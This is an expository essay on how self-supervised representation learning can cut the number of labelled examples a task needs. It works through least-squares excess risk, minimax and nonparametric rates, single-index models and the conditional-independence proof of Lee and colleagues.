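# How self-supervised learning reduces the number of labels a task needs: from the dimension of the input to the dimension of the label

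## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning system on unannotated data, such as photographs or text. The training targets come from the data themselves. For example, the system might receive a photograph with one patch blanked out and have to predict the patch from the rest. One of the main reasons to train this way is to reduce the number of labels needed, which are the annotations that people attach to examples by hand. Labeling takes time even when the photographs themselves are nearly free.

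A small experiment gives an idea of the saving. Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Geoffrey Hinton, two neural-network researchers, wanted a system that could estimate the orientation of a patch cut from a photograph of a face. They had 11,000 patches without labels and only 100, 500 or 1,000 with them, and they tested on the faces of new people. One system worked from the raw pixels. Another worked from features that a neural network had learned without labels, and a third also adjusted those features using the labels. Hinton (2007), in *Deep Belief Nets*, gave these root-mean-square errors:

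| Labels | Raw pixels | Learned features | Learned features, adjusted with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.2 | 17.9 | 15.2 |
| 500 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 | 11.2 | 6.4 |

With 100 labels, the learned features did almost as well as raw pixels with 500, and with 500 labels, they did better than raw pixels with 1,000.

A theoretical argument makes this sort of result quantitative. The number of labelled examples a learner needs grows with the dimension of the input if it starts from raw inputs, but only with the dimension of the label if it starts from a good representation learned without labels. A colour photograph 100 pixels on a side has 30,000 dimensions, while a label that sorts photographs into ten classes has ten. Learning the representation first could therefore reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of thousands. This is far more than the face experiment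 showed, so the argument's premises matter a good deal.

### Terms

An input x is a list of d numbers, and d is the *input dimension*. A label y is either one of k classes or a list of k numbers, and k is the *label dimension*. A class can also be written as a list of k numbers, with a 1 in the position of that class and 0 elsewhere. *Labelled data* are n pairs of an input and its label, and *unlabelled data* are m inputs without labels.

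A predictor f maps x to a guess at y. Its *excess risk* is its expected error on a fresh example minus the expected error of the best possible predictor, f\*. Labels are noisy, so even f\* makes errors, and the subtraction removes this unavoidable part. With squared error, f\*(x) is the average label among all inputs identical to x, written E[y | x], and the excess risk equals E‖f(x) − f\*(x)‖². The *labelled sample complexity* of a method is the number of labelled examples it needs to reach a given error.

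A *representation* ψ is a function that maps an input x to a vector of features, and its *rank* r is the number of directions the features must span. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2021) describes self-supervised learning as two steps. The learner first learns ψ from a *pretext task*, a prediction task whose targets come from the input itself, such as a missing image patch, a missing word or the colours of an image converted to greyscale. It then keeps ψ fixed and fits a linear predictor, called a *linear probe*, to ψ(x) for the *downstream task*, which is the labelled task of interest.

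The probe has two possible sources of error. If no linear function of ψ(x) equals f\*, some excess risk remains even with unlimited labels, and this is called *approximation error*. *Estimation error* occurs when a good linear function exists but the learner has too few labels to find it. The promised saving is in estimation error, and a short calculation gives its size for linear predictors.

### What each feature costs in labels

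Suppose the learner sees p features z, and the label is a single number y = wᵀz + ε, where w is an unknown list of weights and ε is label noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of z. Stack the features of the n labelled examples into an n × p matrix Z, their labels into a vector **y**, and their noise into a vector **ε**. Least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error on those examples:

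ŵ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ**y** = w + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ**ε**

The gap between ŵ and w is therefore pure noise, with mean zero and covariance σ²(ZᵀZ)⁻¹. On a fresh example the squared difference between the fitted prediction and the best one averages

E[(zᵀ(ŵ − w))²] = σ² · trace(Σ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹), where Σ = E[zzᵀ].

When n is much larger than p, ZᵀZ is close to nΣ. The matrix inside the trace is then close to the p × p identity divided by n, whose trace is p/n. So the excess risk is about σ²p/n.

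With n = 10,000 labels and σ² = 1, the excess risk is about 0.1 for p = 1,000 features and about 0.001 for p = 10. (For Gaussian features the exact average is σ²p/(n − p − 1), which gives 0.111 and 0.001.) Reaching an excess risk of 0.01 takes about 100,000 labels with 1,000 features and about 1,000 labels with 10. If the label has several coordinates, the same formula holds with σ² as the noise variance summed over them.

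The covariance Σ cancels, so the formula depends on the number of features but not on how useful they are. A feature with a true weight of zero requires as many extra labels as one that determines the answer. Discarding most of the input before looking at any labels could therefore reduce the number of labels needed, provided the useful features are kept.

Suppose the probe on r features has approximation error a. Its excess risk is then roughly a + σ²r/n, against σ²d/n for a linear predictor on the raw input, if the best predictor is linear there too. The representation gives the lower risk when a is below σ²(d − r)/n. With d = 1,000, r = 10 and σ² = 1, that threshold is 0.099 at 10,000 labels and about 0.001 at a million. Because a does not shrink as n grows, an imperfect representation that helps with few labels becomes worse than the raw input with enough of them. Lee and colleagues suggest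 that a learner with enough labels may have to adjust the representation to remove this error. The face experiment is consistent with this, though it used a different kind of predictor. Adjusting the features there cut the error by 15% with 100 labels and by 43% with 1,000.

### The argument in four premises

With these pieces the argument is short.

1. Without a representation, the number of labels needed grows with d.
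2. There is a representation of small rank r in which the best predictor is nearly linear.
3. A learner can find this representation without labels.
4. There is enough unlabelled data to find it accurately.

Hence the number of labels needed grows with r, which in the cleanest case equals k.

Premises 2 to 4 are enough to derive the conclusion, by setting p = r in the formula above. Premise 1 makes the conclusion a *reduction*. If a supervised learner already needed few labels because someone had built the right assumptions into it, the representation could reduce that number only slightly. The figure σ²d/n is only a baseline for linear predictors, and real supervised learners can do better or worse.

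Premise 2 is nearly empty on its own, because every task has a representation that satisfies it. The best predictor f\* maps inputs to k numbers, so it is itself a representation of rank at most k, and f\* is exactly linear in it. But computing f\* is what the labels were needed for. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on premise 3, that a procedure which never sees a label can find a representation that is as good. Lee and colleagues prove this for one kind of pretext task, predicting one part of the input from another, when the two parts carry no information about each other once the label is known.

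That condition also gives r = k. If the two halves of a photograph share only the class of the object in it, then only the class helps predict one half from the other. In real photographs, the halves also share the lighting, the weather and the camera. A representation good enough to predict one half from the other has to encode these as well as the class, so r is larger than k.

A toy example in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) illustrates premises 3 and 4. The inputs are points on two intersecting discs in three dimensions, one disc per class. The learner uses between 10 and 1,000 unlabelled points to learn a two-dimensional representation, then fits a linear classifier on 15 labelled points. A supervised classifier trained on the 15 labelled points alone reached 70% accuracy. Kernel PCA, a classical method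 that looks for the directions in which data vary most, produced an uninformative representation, and more unlabelled data did not improve it. VICReg, a self-supervised method that trains a network to give an input and an altered copy of it similar features, improved with more unlabelled data and nearly separated the classes with 1,000 points.

Whether unlabelled data help therefore depends on how the learner uses them. One of the two kinds of altered copy in the example is somewhat suspect because it rotates each point within the disc that forms its class, which requires knowing the class. Esser and colleagues call this version hypothetical and label-dependent. The other kind blanks out each coordinate with probability one half, without using the class, and it nearly separated the classes too.

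The pretext task is itself a prediction problem that starts from the raw input. The reasons a supervised learner needs more labels as d grows therefore apply to it too, and the input dimension mostly reappears in m, the number of unlabelled examples. Premise 4 is easy to grant because unlabelled data are easy to collect, and Lee and colleagues grant it in their simplest theorem by assuming that the learner has solved the pretext task perfectly.

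### The bits-per-example argument

People often confuse the argument above with an older and better-known one for learning from unlabelled data, the argument that an input contains far more information than a label, so a learner that predicts inputs learns more from each example. Its best-known advocates are Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks.

Hinton, Revow and Dayan gave an early written version of the claim in 1994, in *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Mixtures of Linear Models*. A label that picks one of ten digits supplies log₂ 10 bits, about 3.3, so N labels put only N log₂ 10 bits of constraint on a network's parameters. They instead trained networks to reconstruct the images, with a separate set of networks for each digit, and found that 7,000 images, whose labels amount to about 23,000 bits, were enough to fit 384,000 parameters. The system did not reduce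 the number of labels needed, because it used the label of every training image to determine which digit's networks to train on it.

*Varieties of Helmholtz Machine* (Dayan and Hinton, 1996) gives the most careful version of the argument. It uses the minimum description length framework, which measures learning by how much a model shortens the message needed to transmit the data. In supervised learning the message is the labels, so each example provides at most as many bits about the parameters as there are predictable bits in its label. In unsupervised learning the message is the inputs, so the limit is the redundancy of the input, which is typically much larger.

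The word "redundancy" matters, but later versions of the claim left it out. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) says that each example constrains a generative model, one that learns to produce inputs, by the number of bits needed to specify the input. This overstates the constraint, because an image of pure static takes more bits to specify than any photograph of the same size but contains nothing to learn.

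Hinton's most quoted version of the claim is about brains. He wrote on Reddit in 2014 that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so we have many more parameters than data (copied in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA*, 2016). He added that perception is the only place to get 10⁵ dimensions of constraint per second. Over 10⁹ seconds, that gives 10¹⁴ constraints, or one per synapse. LeCun quoted this passage in *A Path to AI* (2017) and added that Hinton had been saying it since the late 1970s.

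LeCun's own version compares the kinds of learning to parts of a cake. The news outlet Synced (2019) dates the original slide to the 2016 NIPS conference. Reinforcement learning, where the machine receives an occasional reward, is the cherry, with a few bits for some samples. Supervised learning is the icing, with 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and unsupervised learning is the cake itself, with millions of bits per sample. In the 2017 slides, LeCun warned that the millions are "unreliable bits". *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019) calls the cake self-supervised learning and keeps the same numbers.

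The arithmetic can support premise 1. If singling out the right predictor takes B bits, and each label supplies at most log₂ k of them, then a learner with nothing else to go on needs at least B/log₂ k labels. This bound is less informative about large networks than it seems, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to B. Training methods tend to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others, and this can determine the predictor when the labels don't. Hinton made a related point in the same Reddit answers, suggesting that noise in the brain's signals acts as a strong regulariser (something that reduces overfitting) and helps the brain cope with having thousands of times more parameters than experiences.

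The arithmetic does not establish premises 2 and 3, because bits about the input need not be bits about the label. Suppose each input has 2,000 coordinates. The first 1,000 are independent random numbers, and the label is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The other 1,000 are all copies of one further random number. This input is highly redundant, so by Dayan and Hinton's count an unsupervised learner can gain a great deal from every example. But it can learn only that the last 1,000 coordinates agree. The weights on the first 1,000 remain unknown, and learning them from n labels still leaves an excess risk of about 1,000σ²/n, however much unlabelled data there is.

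Dayan and Hinton saw this, and wrote that the extra information "may be irrelevant to the labels". In the worst case they described, the label is unrelated to the hidden causes that generated the input. "Luckily, the world is not like this", they wrote. They argued that the responses we want from a learner almost always have a simpler relation to the way the data were generated than to the raw data. Ten years later, Hinton (2006) repeated this condition in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* and gave the example of a set of dog photographs. The position, size, shape and colour of the dog explain most of the complicated correlations between pixels, and some of these variables also predict the class.

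Hinton's supporting experiment used images of handwritten digits, each a list of 784 numbers. He used the hardest version of the task, in which the learner knows nothing about the geometry of images and may not train on distorted copies of them. The best published error rate for a network trained only with labels was 1.6%, and learning features from the images first reduced it to 1.12%. That is good evidence that the features were relevant to the labels. But the whole training set was labeled, so the experiment showed a lower error with plentiful labels and did not measure how many labels the features could have replaced. Counting bits could not have predicted that number either. The calculation includes neither r nor the excess risk, so a ratio of a million bits to ten does not mean that a learner needs a hundred-thousandth of the labels.

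## How many labels supervised learning needs without a representation

Premise 1 is that without a representation, the number of labels grows with d. The figure σ²d/n came from least squares, but no other method does better when the target is linear and otherwise unrestricted.

### Linear targets with no restriction

Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, judged each method by its excess risk on the weights w for which it does worst. The *minimax risk* is the lowest worst-case risk that any method can reach. Mourtada proved that least squares reaches it exactly, for every noise level and essentially every distribution of inputs, and that the minimax risk is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1). With d = 1,000, n = 10,000 and σ² = 1, this bound is 0.1111, which matches the exact minimax risk for Gaussian inputs to four decimal places. With fewer labels than dimensions, the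 minimax risk is infinite.

The proof starts by supposing that w is drawn from a Gaussian. The method with the lowest average risk is then ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. As the variance of w grows, the penalty shrinks to zero and the average risk of ridge regression rises to that of least squares. Any method's worst-case risk is at least as high as its average risk, so no method has a lower worst-case risk than least squares.

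The second step bounds that risk from below. When the test input is added to the n training inputs, each of the n + 1 inputs has a *leverage* v between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly its own label affects the fitted value there. The leverages sum to d, so they average d/(n + 1). The minimax risk equals σ²E[v/(1 − v)], where v is the test input's leverage. Since v/(1 − v) curves upwards, its average is at least its value at the average v, so the risk is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1).

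The theorem holds separately for each distribution of inputs, so a learner that already knows the distribution does no better. Unlimited unlabelled data would give the learner only that distribution, so unlabelled data cannot reduce the number of labels in the case where premise 1 holds most clearly. Any reduction has to come from a restriction on how the label depends on the input, and a supervised learner may be able to use that restriction too.

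### Smooth targets

The number of labels grows much faster when f\* can be any smooth function. Stone (1982) proved in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* that if f\* has s bounded derivatives, the best achievable error shrinks as n^(−s/(2s+d)). Excess risk is the square of this error, so it shrinks as n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

We can derive this rate from the formula relating estimation error to the number of features. If we divide the input space into cells of side b and fit a separate polynomial in each, there are about b^(−d) cells, so the estimation error is about σ²b^(−d)/n. Within a cell, the polynomial misses f\* by about b^s, which adds about b^(2s) to the excess risk. Smaller cells reduce this approximation error but increase the estimation error. The two balance when b is about n^(−1/(2s+d)), which gives a total of about n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

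If the constants are all 1, reaching an excess risk of ε takes (1/ε)^(1+d/(2s)) labels. With s = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 labels for d = 2 and 10¹² for d = 20. The real constants are unknown, but they cancel when comparing two levels of risk. Halving the risk takes 2.8 times as many labels for d = 2 and 64 times as many for d = 20. The exponent depends only on the ratio d/s, so extra smoothness can make up for extra dimensions. A function of 20 variables with 20 derivatives again takes 1,000 labels. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) points out that if d grows in proportion to log n, the rate does not go to zero at all.

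For a photograph with 30,000 dimensions, the same arithmetic gives about 10^15,002 labels. But *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) notes that in practice networks often learn to classify images from a few hundred or a few thousand examples per class. The number of pixels is therefore the wrong measure of how difficult the task is.

### How supervised learning escapes the dimension of the input

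Sparsity is the simplest assumption that reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose the target is linear but only q of the d weights are nonzero, and the learner doesn't know which. According to *A note on the minimax risk of sparse linear regression* (2024), the minimax risk is of order σ²q log(d/q)/n, provided that no small group of coordinates is nearly redundant. With d = 1,000 and q = 10, the factor q log(d/q) is about 46, compared with 1,000 without sparsity. Increasing d to a million raises this factor only to about 115. The logarithm comes from having to find the right coordinates, since the number of ways to choose q out of d has a logarithm of roughly q log(d/q).

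Ridge regression provides another escape, when the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. Let μ₁, μ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the covariance Σ, which are the variances along its principal directions, and let the penalty be nλ‖w‖². For large n the estimation error is at most about σ²d_λ/n, where

d_λ = Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ)

is the *effective dimension*. A direction with variance far above λ counts as almost one dimension, and a direction with variance far below λ counts as almost none. The penalty also shrinks the weights, which adds an error of at most λ‖w‖²/4.

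Suppose μⱼ = 1/j², d = 1,000 and λ = 0.001. The effective dimension is about 48, and increasing d to a million with the same pattern of variances would only raise it to 49. With 10,000 labels, σ² = 1 and ‖w‖ = 1, the excess risk is at most about 0.005, compared with 0.111 for unrestricted targets. This is consistent with Mourtada's theorem, which allows arbitrarily large weights. Ridge regression does well here because ‖w‖ is modest, so the label cannot depend heavily on directions in which the input barely varies.

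Nonlinear targets become easier to learn if the inputs lie on or near a set of low *intrinsic dimension* d₀, such as a curved surface inside the space of all images. One definition sets d₀ so that the number of boxes of side b needed to cover the data grows as b^(−d₀) as b shrinks. Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, proved that a suitably sized deep network with the smallest possible training error has an excess risk of order n^(−2s/(2s+d₀)), up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent depends on d₀ instead of the input dimension, even though the network uses no unlabelled data.

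Logarithmic factors can matter more than they seem to. Earlier guarantees for fully connected networks had an extra factor of at least (log n)⁴. Nagler and Langer point out that when s = 1 and d = 10, a bound containing that factor gets worse with every extra label until there are more than 10¹⁰ of them. Their own bound improves from the third label onwards.

Pope and colleagues tested whether the intrinsic dimension matters in practice. They used an image generator to make pictures of two dog breeds, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's input numbers free to vary, and trained the same network to tell the breeds apart. The network needed more labels to reach a given error when more numbers were free. When they kept 128 numbers free and resized the pictures to between 16 and 256 pixels on a side, the number of labels needed hardly changed. The second result is less surprising, because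 they enlarged pictures by copying pixels, which adds coordinates but no information.

They also estimated that photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, have an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43, although each has 150,528 pixel values. These estimates are probably too low. The method infers the dimension from the distances between neighbouring images, and *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later work found it severely underestimates the dimension. For handwritten digits, Pope and colleagues' estimates range from 7 to 13, whereas the newer method described in that paper gives 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight estimators, whose results for the digit 1 alone ranged from 8 to 85.

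Even if 43 is the correct dimension, it is too high to explain why images are learnable. With s = 2 and an excess risk of 0.01, the smooth-function formula gives about 3 × 10²³ labels. Something else about the targets must make them easier to learn than an arbitrary smooth function.

A plausible candidate is composition, where f\* is built in stages from functions that each use only a few inputs. Nagler and Langer proved that the rate then depends only on the hardest stage, the one with the largest ratio of dimension to smoothness. If a function of 20 variables combines them two at a time, and each combining function has two derivatives, the exponent is the same as for d = 2. Ignoring constants, the estimate falls from 10¹² labels to about 1,000. But the method has to be able to use this structure. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation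 function*, showed that deep networks adapt to composition, while estimators built from wavelets, a fixed set of localised waves, cannot.

### When the structure is hard to find

These guarantees for networks assume that training finds the smallest possible training error. Training may not find it, and then the number of labels needed depends on the algorithm as well as the target.

The standard test case is the *single-index model*, in which the label depends on the input x only through one unknown direction w of length one: y = φ(z) + noise, where z = wᵀx. The inputs are standard Gaussian, so their distribution is the same in every direction and contains no information about w. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with unlimited computation, a search over all directions finds w from a number of labels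 proportional to the input dimension d. Someone who already knew w would only have to fit a function of one variable, and the number of labels needed for that does not depend on d.

Two exponents determine how many more labels an efficient algorithm needs. Both are defined using the Hermite polynomials, which begin h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 and h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6. These polynomials are uncorrelated with each other when z is Gaussian.

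- The *information exponent* ℓ is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which E[y hⱼ(z)] is not zero.
- The *generative exponent* g is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which E[hⱼ(z) | y] is not zero for every y. Equivalently, it is the smallest information exponent obtainable by first applying some function to the labels, so g is never larger than ℓ.

The two exponents differ for the target φ = h₃. Its information exponent is 3, because y is uncorrelated with h₁ and h₂. But h₃(z) exceeds 0.82 only when z is above 2, so if there is no noise, averaging the inputs whose labels exceed 0.82 gives a vector that points towards w, and g = 1. For φ(z) = z², z and −z give the same label, so averaging inputs selected by their labels doesn't reveal the direction of w, and both exponents are 2.

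The number of labels needed by online gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights using each labelled example once, grows with the information exponent ℓ. A version of the calculation in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why. A neuron starts in a random direction, whose overlap with w is about 1/√d. The average gradient pulls it towards w with a strength of about (1/√d)^(ℓ−1), while the gradient from a single example has length about √d, nearly all of it noise. Averaging n gradients gives a direction whose overlap with w is about √n · d^(−ℓ/2). For this to exceed the neuron's initial overlap of 1/√d, n must be at least about d^(ℓ−1).

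Earlier proofs that this many labels are necessary applied to modified versions of the algorithm, for example with the weights confined to a sphere. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proved it for the unmodified algorithm, up to logarithmic factors. The result also covers deep networks, as long as rare, very large gradients do not dominate training.

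Better algorithms need far fewer labels. The table gives the counts for d = 1,000, with constants and logarithms left out.

| Method | Labels needed | φ = h₃ (ℓ = 3, g = 1) | φ(z) = z² exp(−z²) (ℓ = g = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over all directions | d | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Online gradient descent | d^max(ℓ−1, 1) | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| The same with a smoothed objective | d^max(ℓ/2, 1) | 32,000 | 10⁶ |
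| Gradient descent that reuses batches | d^max(g−1, 1) | 1,000 | 10⁹ |
| Best known efficient methods | d^max(g/2, 1) | 1,000 | 10⁶ |

The fourth row comes from *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024). When a network takes a second step on an example it has just used, its output there already depends on the label y, so the new gradient contains a nonlinear function of y, which has the same effect as transforming the labels. In the paper's experiment with h₃, a network that reused its data reached a low error with roughly d labels, while the same network trained online made no real progress even with on the order of d² labels. Every polynomial φ has g of at most 2, so about d labels are enough for any polynomial. Kernel methods, which use a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, need about d^q labels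 for a polynomial of degree q.

Damian and colleagues found the first efficient method that matches the last row, and Chen and colleagues matched it with a two-layer network trained by a modified gradient method. In their simulations with z² exp(−z²), the number of labels grew roughly as d², as predicted. Damian and colleagues also proved that no *statistical query* algorithm, meaning one that uses the data only through noisy averages, can do better. This is good evidence of a real barrier, but it doesn't prove that every efficient algorithm faces it. Some methods outside this class, such as lattice reduction on noise-free labels, beat limits of this kind.

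Reusing data can also remove a logarithmic factor from the number of labels needed. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* that, for a truncated version of φ(z) = z², training on the whole dataset at every step takes about d labels, while online training takes d log d. Without the truncation, training on the whole dataset had no such advantage.

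A task whose label depends on several directions does not necessarily need many more labels. In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a two-layer network learns a polynomial of r unknown directions from about d labels, when r is fixed and a suitable loss function makes all r directions visible at second order. But *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that heavy label noise can open a large gap between what is possible to learn and what can be learned efficiently, even when g = 2.

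Sparsity also reduces the number of labels needed here. If w has q nonzero coordinates, with q much smaller than √d, Chen and colleagues need about q^g labels, up to logarithmic factors. For q = 10 and g = 2, that is on the order of 100 labels times logarithmic factors, even if d is a million.

### What counts as a fair baseline

Premise 1 is therefore true of some supervised learners and false of others. A fair baseline is the best supervised method that has the same structural knowledge as the self-supervised one and lacks only the unlabelled data. If the self-supervised method trains on cropped photographs because cropping rarely changes the class, the supervised method should too. It should also be able to reuse its labelled data and use a well-chosen penalty.

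The apparent saving can depend heavily on the baseline. For the sparse linear target with d = 1,000 and q = 10, a representation that supplied the ten relevant coordinates would, ignoring constants, reduce the number of labels needed to a hundredth of what least squares needs, or about a fifth of what a good sparse method needs.

Hinton's digit experiment comes close to the standard because it compared pretraining with the best published supervised network under the same restrictions, but it did not measure a saving in labels. The face experiment did measure one, but the only purely supervised method it compared against has not been shown to be the best available. The two-disc example of Esser and colleagues clearly fails the standard in the version that rotates points within their own disc, because a supervised learner allowed the same rotations could generate any number of labelled points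 from its original 15.

The theoretical comparison of σ²r/n with σ²d/n has a similar weakness. Its cleanest case assumes that two parts of the input are independent given the label, but a supervised learner could also use that fact, for example by fitting a model to each part and combining them. Tinati and Tu's tangent-space baseline, discussed later with unlabelled data, is an attempt at a fairer comparison. For single-index models, pretraining should be compared with a supervised baseline of d^max(g/2, 1) labels, or about q^g when the direction is known to be sparse. Online gradient descent is a much weaker baseline, and on a target like h₃ a supervised learner can beat it just by using its labels twice.

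## Why predicting one part of an input from another can reveal the label

Premise 3 is that a learner can find a good representation without seeing any labels. Lee and colleagues illustrate how this could work with a system that sorts photographs into deserts, forests and seas. Its pretext task is to predict the colours of a photograph from a greyscale copy. Suppose the greyscale copy helps with this only by showing which kind of landscape the photograph contains. Then the best prediction of the colours depends on the copy only through the probabilities of desert, forest and sea, which are what the downstream task needs.

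### The proof

We split the input into two parts, X₁ with d₁ coordinates and X₂ with d₂. In the example, X₁ is the greyscale copy and X₂ is the colours. The learner uses unlabelled data to find the function of X₁ that predicts X₂ with the smallest squared error, which is the conditional average ψ(x₁) = E[X₂ | X₁ = x₁]. We assume for now that it has enough unlabelled data and a flexible enough model to find ψ exactly. We also assume that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the class Y, a condition called *conditional independence*.

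Write p_y(x₁) for the probability of class y given x₁, and μ_y for the average of X₂ within class y. Then

ψ(x₁) = E[X₂ | X₁ = x₁]

= Σ_y p_y(x₁) · E[X₂ | X₁ = x₁, Y = y]

= Σ_y p_y(x₁) · μ_y.

The second line is the law of total expectation. The average of X₂ over all inputs whose first part is x₁ is the sum of the averages within each class, each weighted by the fraction of those inputs in that class. The third line uses conditional independence. Within class y, knowing x₁ does not change the average of X₂, so that average is μ_y.

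Only the weights depend on x₁. Let p(x₁) be the vector of the k class probabilities, and let M be the d₂ × k matrix whose columns are the class means μ_y, so that ψ(x₁) = M p(x₁). If M has rank k, some matrix B satisfies BM = I, so p(x₁) = Bψ(x₁). When the label is written as a one-hot vector of length k, the best predictor f\* is p. So f\* is a linear function of ψ, and the approximation error is zero.

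The proof holds whatever the shape of p, which may be a highly nonlinear function of x₁. The learner fits that nonlinearity during the pretext task, without labels, so the linear probe only has to undo the multiplication by M.

The derivation uses conditional independence only in its last line, and only for the fact that, given the class, the average of X₂ doesn't depend on x₁. How much X₂ varies may still depend on x₁. *Surrogate learning with mean independence* (2009), a blog post that derives the two-class version, assumes only this weaker condition, which it still calls "a pretty strong assumption" because it is stronger than a lack of correlation.

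### Cats and dogs

Suppose the classes are cat and dog, and X₂ records two yes-or-no facts about a hidden patch of the photograph: whether it shows a pointed ear, and whether it shows a tongue. Let the class means be (0.8, 0.1) for cats and (0.2, 0.5) for dogs. If the visible part of a photograph gives a 70% probability of cat, then

ψ = 0.7 × (0.8, 0.1) + 0.3 × (0.2, 0.5) = (0.62, 0.22).

The first coordinate of ψ rises linearly with P(cat), from 0.2 when the label is certainly dog to 0.8 when it is certainly cat. So P(cat) = (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.7. The second coordinate gives the same answer, (0.5 − 0.22)/0.4 = 0.7.

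As P(cat) rises from 0 to 1, ψ moves along a straight line from the dog mean to the cat mean. A learner without labels can therefore order the photographs from the most certain examples of one class to the most certain examples of the other. It doesn't know which end is cats, or where on the line P(cat) is one half. *Surrogate learning with mean independence* makes the same observation, and adds that once we know which class has the higher mean, we need labels only to set a threshold.

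### When the class means coincide

If the mean of X₂ were (0.5, 0.3) for both cats and dogs, ψ would be (0.5, 0.3) for every photograph, and no probe could recover the class from it. The means can be equal even when X₂ determines the class. Suppose X₂ is a single number that is always 0.5 for cats and is 0 or 1 with equal probability for dogs. Anyone who sees X₂ knows the class, but its mean is 0.5 for both.

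A different prediction target can fix this. If X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent, X₁ and any function of X₂ are too, so the learner could predict the square of X₂ instead. The mean of the square is 0.25 for cats and 0.5 for dogs, which is enough to separate them. But choosing a good function may require some knowledge of the task.

With more than two classes, ψ can lose information even when all the class means differ. If foxes are added with a mean of (0.5, 0.3), halfway between cats and dogs, a photograph that certainly shows a fox has the same ψ as one that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. Lee and colleagues therefore require M to have rank k, so X₂ must have at least k coordinates.

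Rank k is slightly more than a probe needs if it can add a constant to its prediction. The means then only have to avoid cases like the fox, where one mean is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to 1 (some may be negative). For two classes, it is enough that the means differ. One of Lee and colleagues' own examples shows the difference. Two equally common classes have labels −1 and +1, and the two parts are Gaussian with means Yv₁ and Yv₂ and independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. (I.e. each class is a round cloud of points, and the two clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin.) The class means of X₂ are v₂ and −v₂, which have rank 1 instead of 2. But

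ψ(x₁) = tanh(v₁ᵀx₁) · v₂ and f\*(x₁) = tanh(v₁ᵀx₁),

so f\* is still linear in ψ, although it is not linear in x₁.

When ψ is inexact, its errors matter more the closer together the means are. In the cat and dog example, the means are 0.6 apart in the first coordinate of ψ, so an error of 0.03 in that coordinate shifts the probability recovered from it by 0.05. If the means were 0.06 apart, the same error would shift the probability by 0.5.

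### How many labels the probe needs

The representation ψ has d₂ coordinates, possibly thousands, but ψ(x₁) is always a combination of the k class means, so it lies in a k-dimensional space. Least squares can fit noise only in those k directions, so the excess risk is about σ²k/n instead of σ²d₂/n.

Lee and colleagues prove an upper bound of this size, up to constants and a factor logarithmic in k. It holds with high probability when n is large compared with k and the features rarely take extreme values. (A small 2 follows the bound in the paper. It marks a footnote about the logarithms, so the bound is not squared.)

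For class labels, σ² is the average of 1 − Σ_y p_y(x₁)², which is at most 1. A photograph with a 70% probability of being a cat and a 30% probability of being one other class contributes 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42, and one whose class is certain contributes nothing. With ten classes and 1,000 labels, the excess risk is at most about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound does not depend on the dimension of X₁, because the learner has already dealt with it in finding ψ.

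### The Gaussian case

When X₁, X₂ and Y are jointly Gaussian, every best predictor is linear, which allows a direct comparison with least squares on the raw input. Here Y is a list of k numbers instead of a class, and all means are zero. Write Σ₂₁ for the covariance between X₂ and X₁, and similarly for the other pairs. Conditional independence is now equivalent to

Σ₂₁ = Σ₂Y Σ_YY⁻¹ Σ_Y1,

which means that all the correlation between the two parts comes from the label. The best prediction of X₂ is ψ(x₁) = Σ₂₁Σ₁₁⁻¹x₁, and the best prediction of Y is f\*(x₁) = Σ_Y1Σ₁₁⁻¹x₁. Substituting the first formula into ψ gives

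ψ(x₁) = Σ₂Y Σ_YY⁻¹ f\*(x₁).

If Σ₂Y has rank k, we can undo the multiplication, so f\* is again linear in ψ. The number of labels needed falls from order d₁ to order k.

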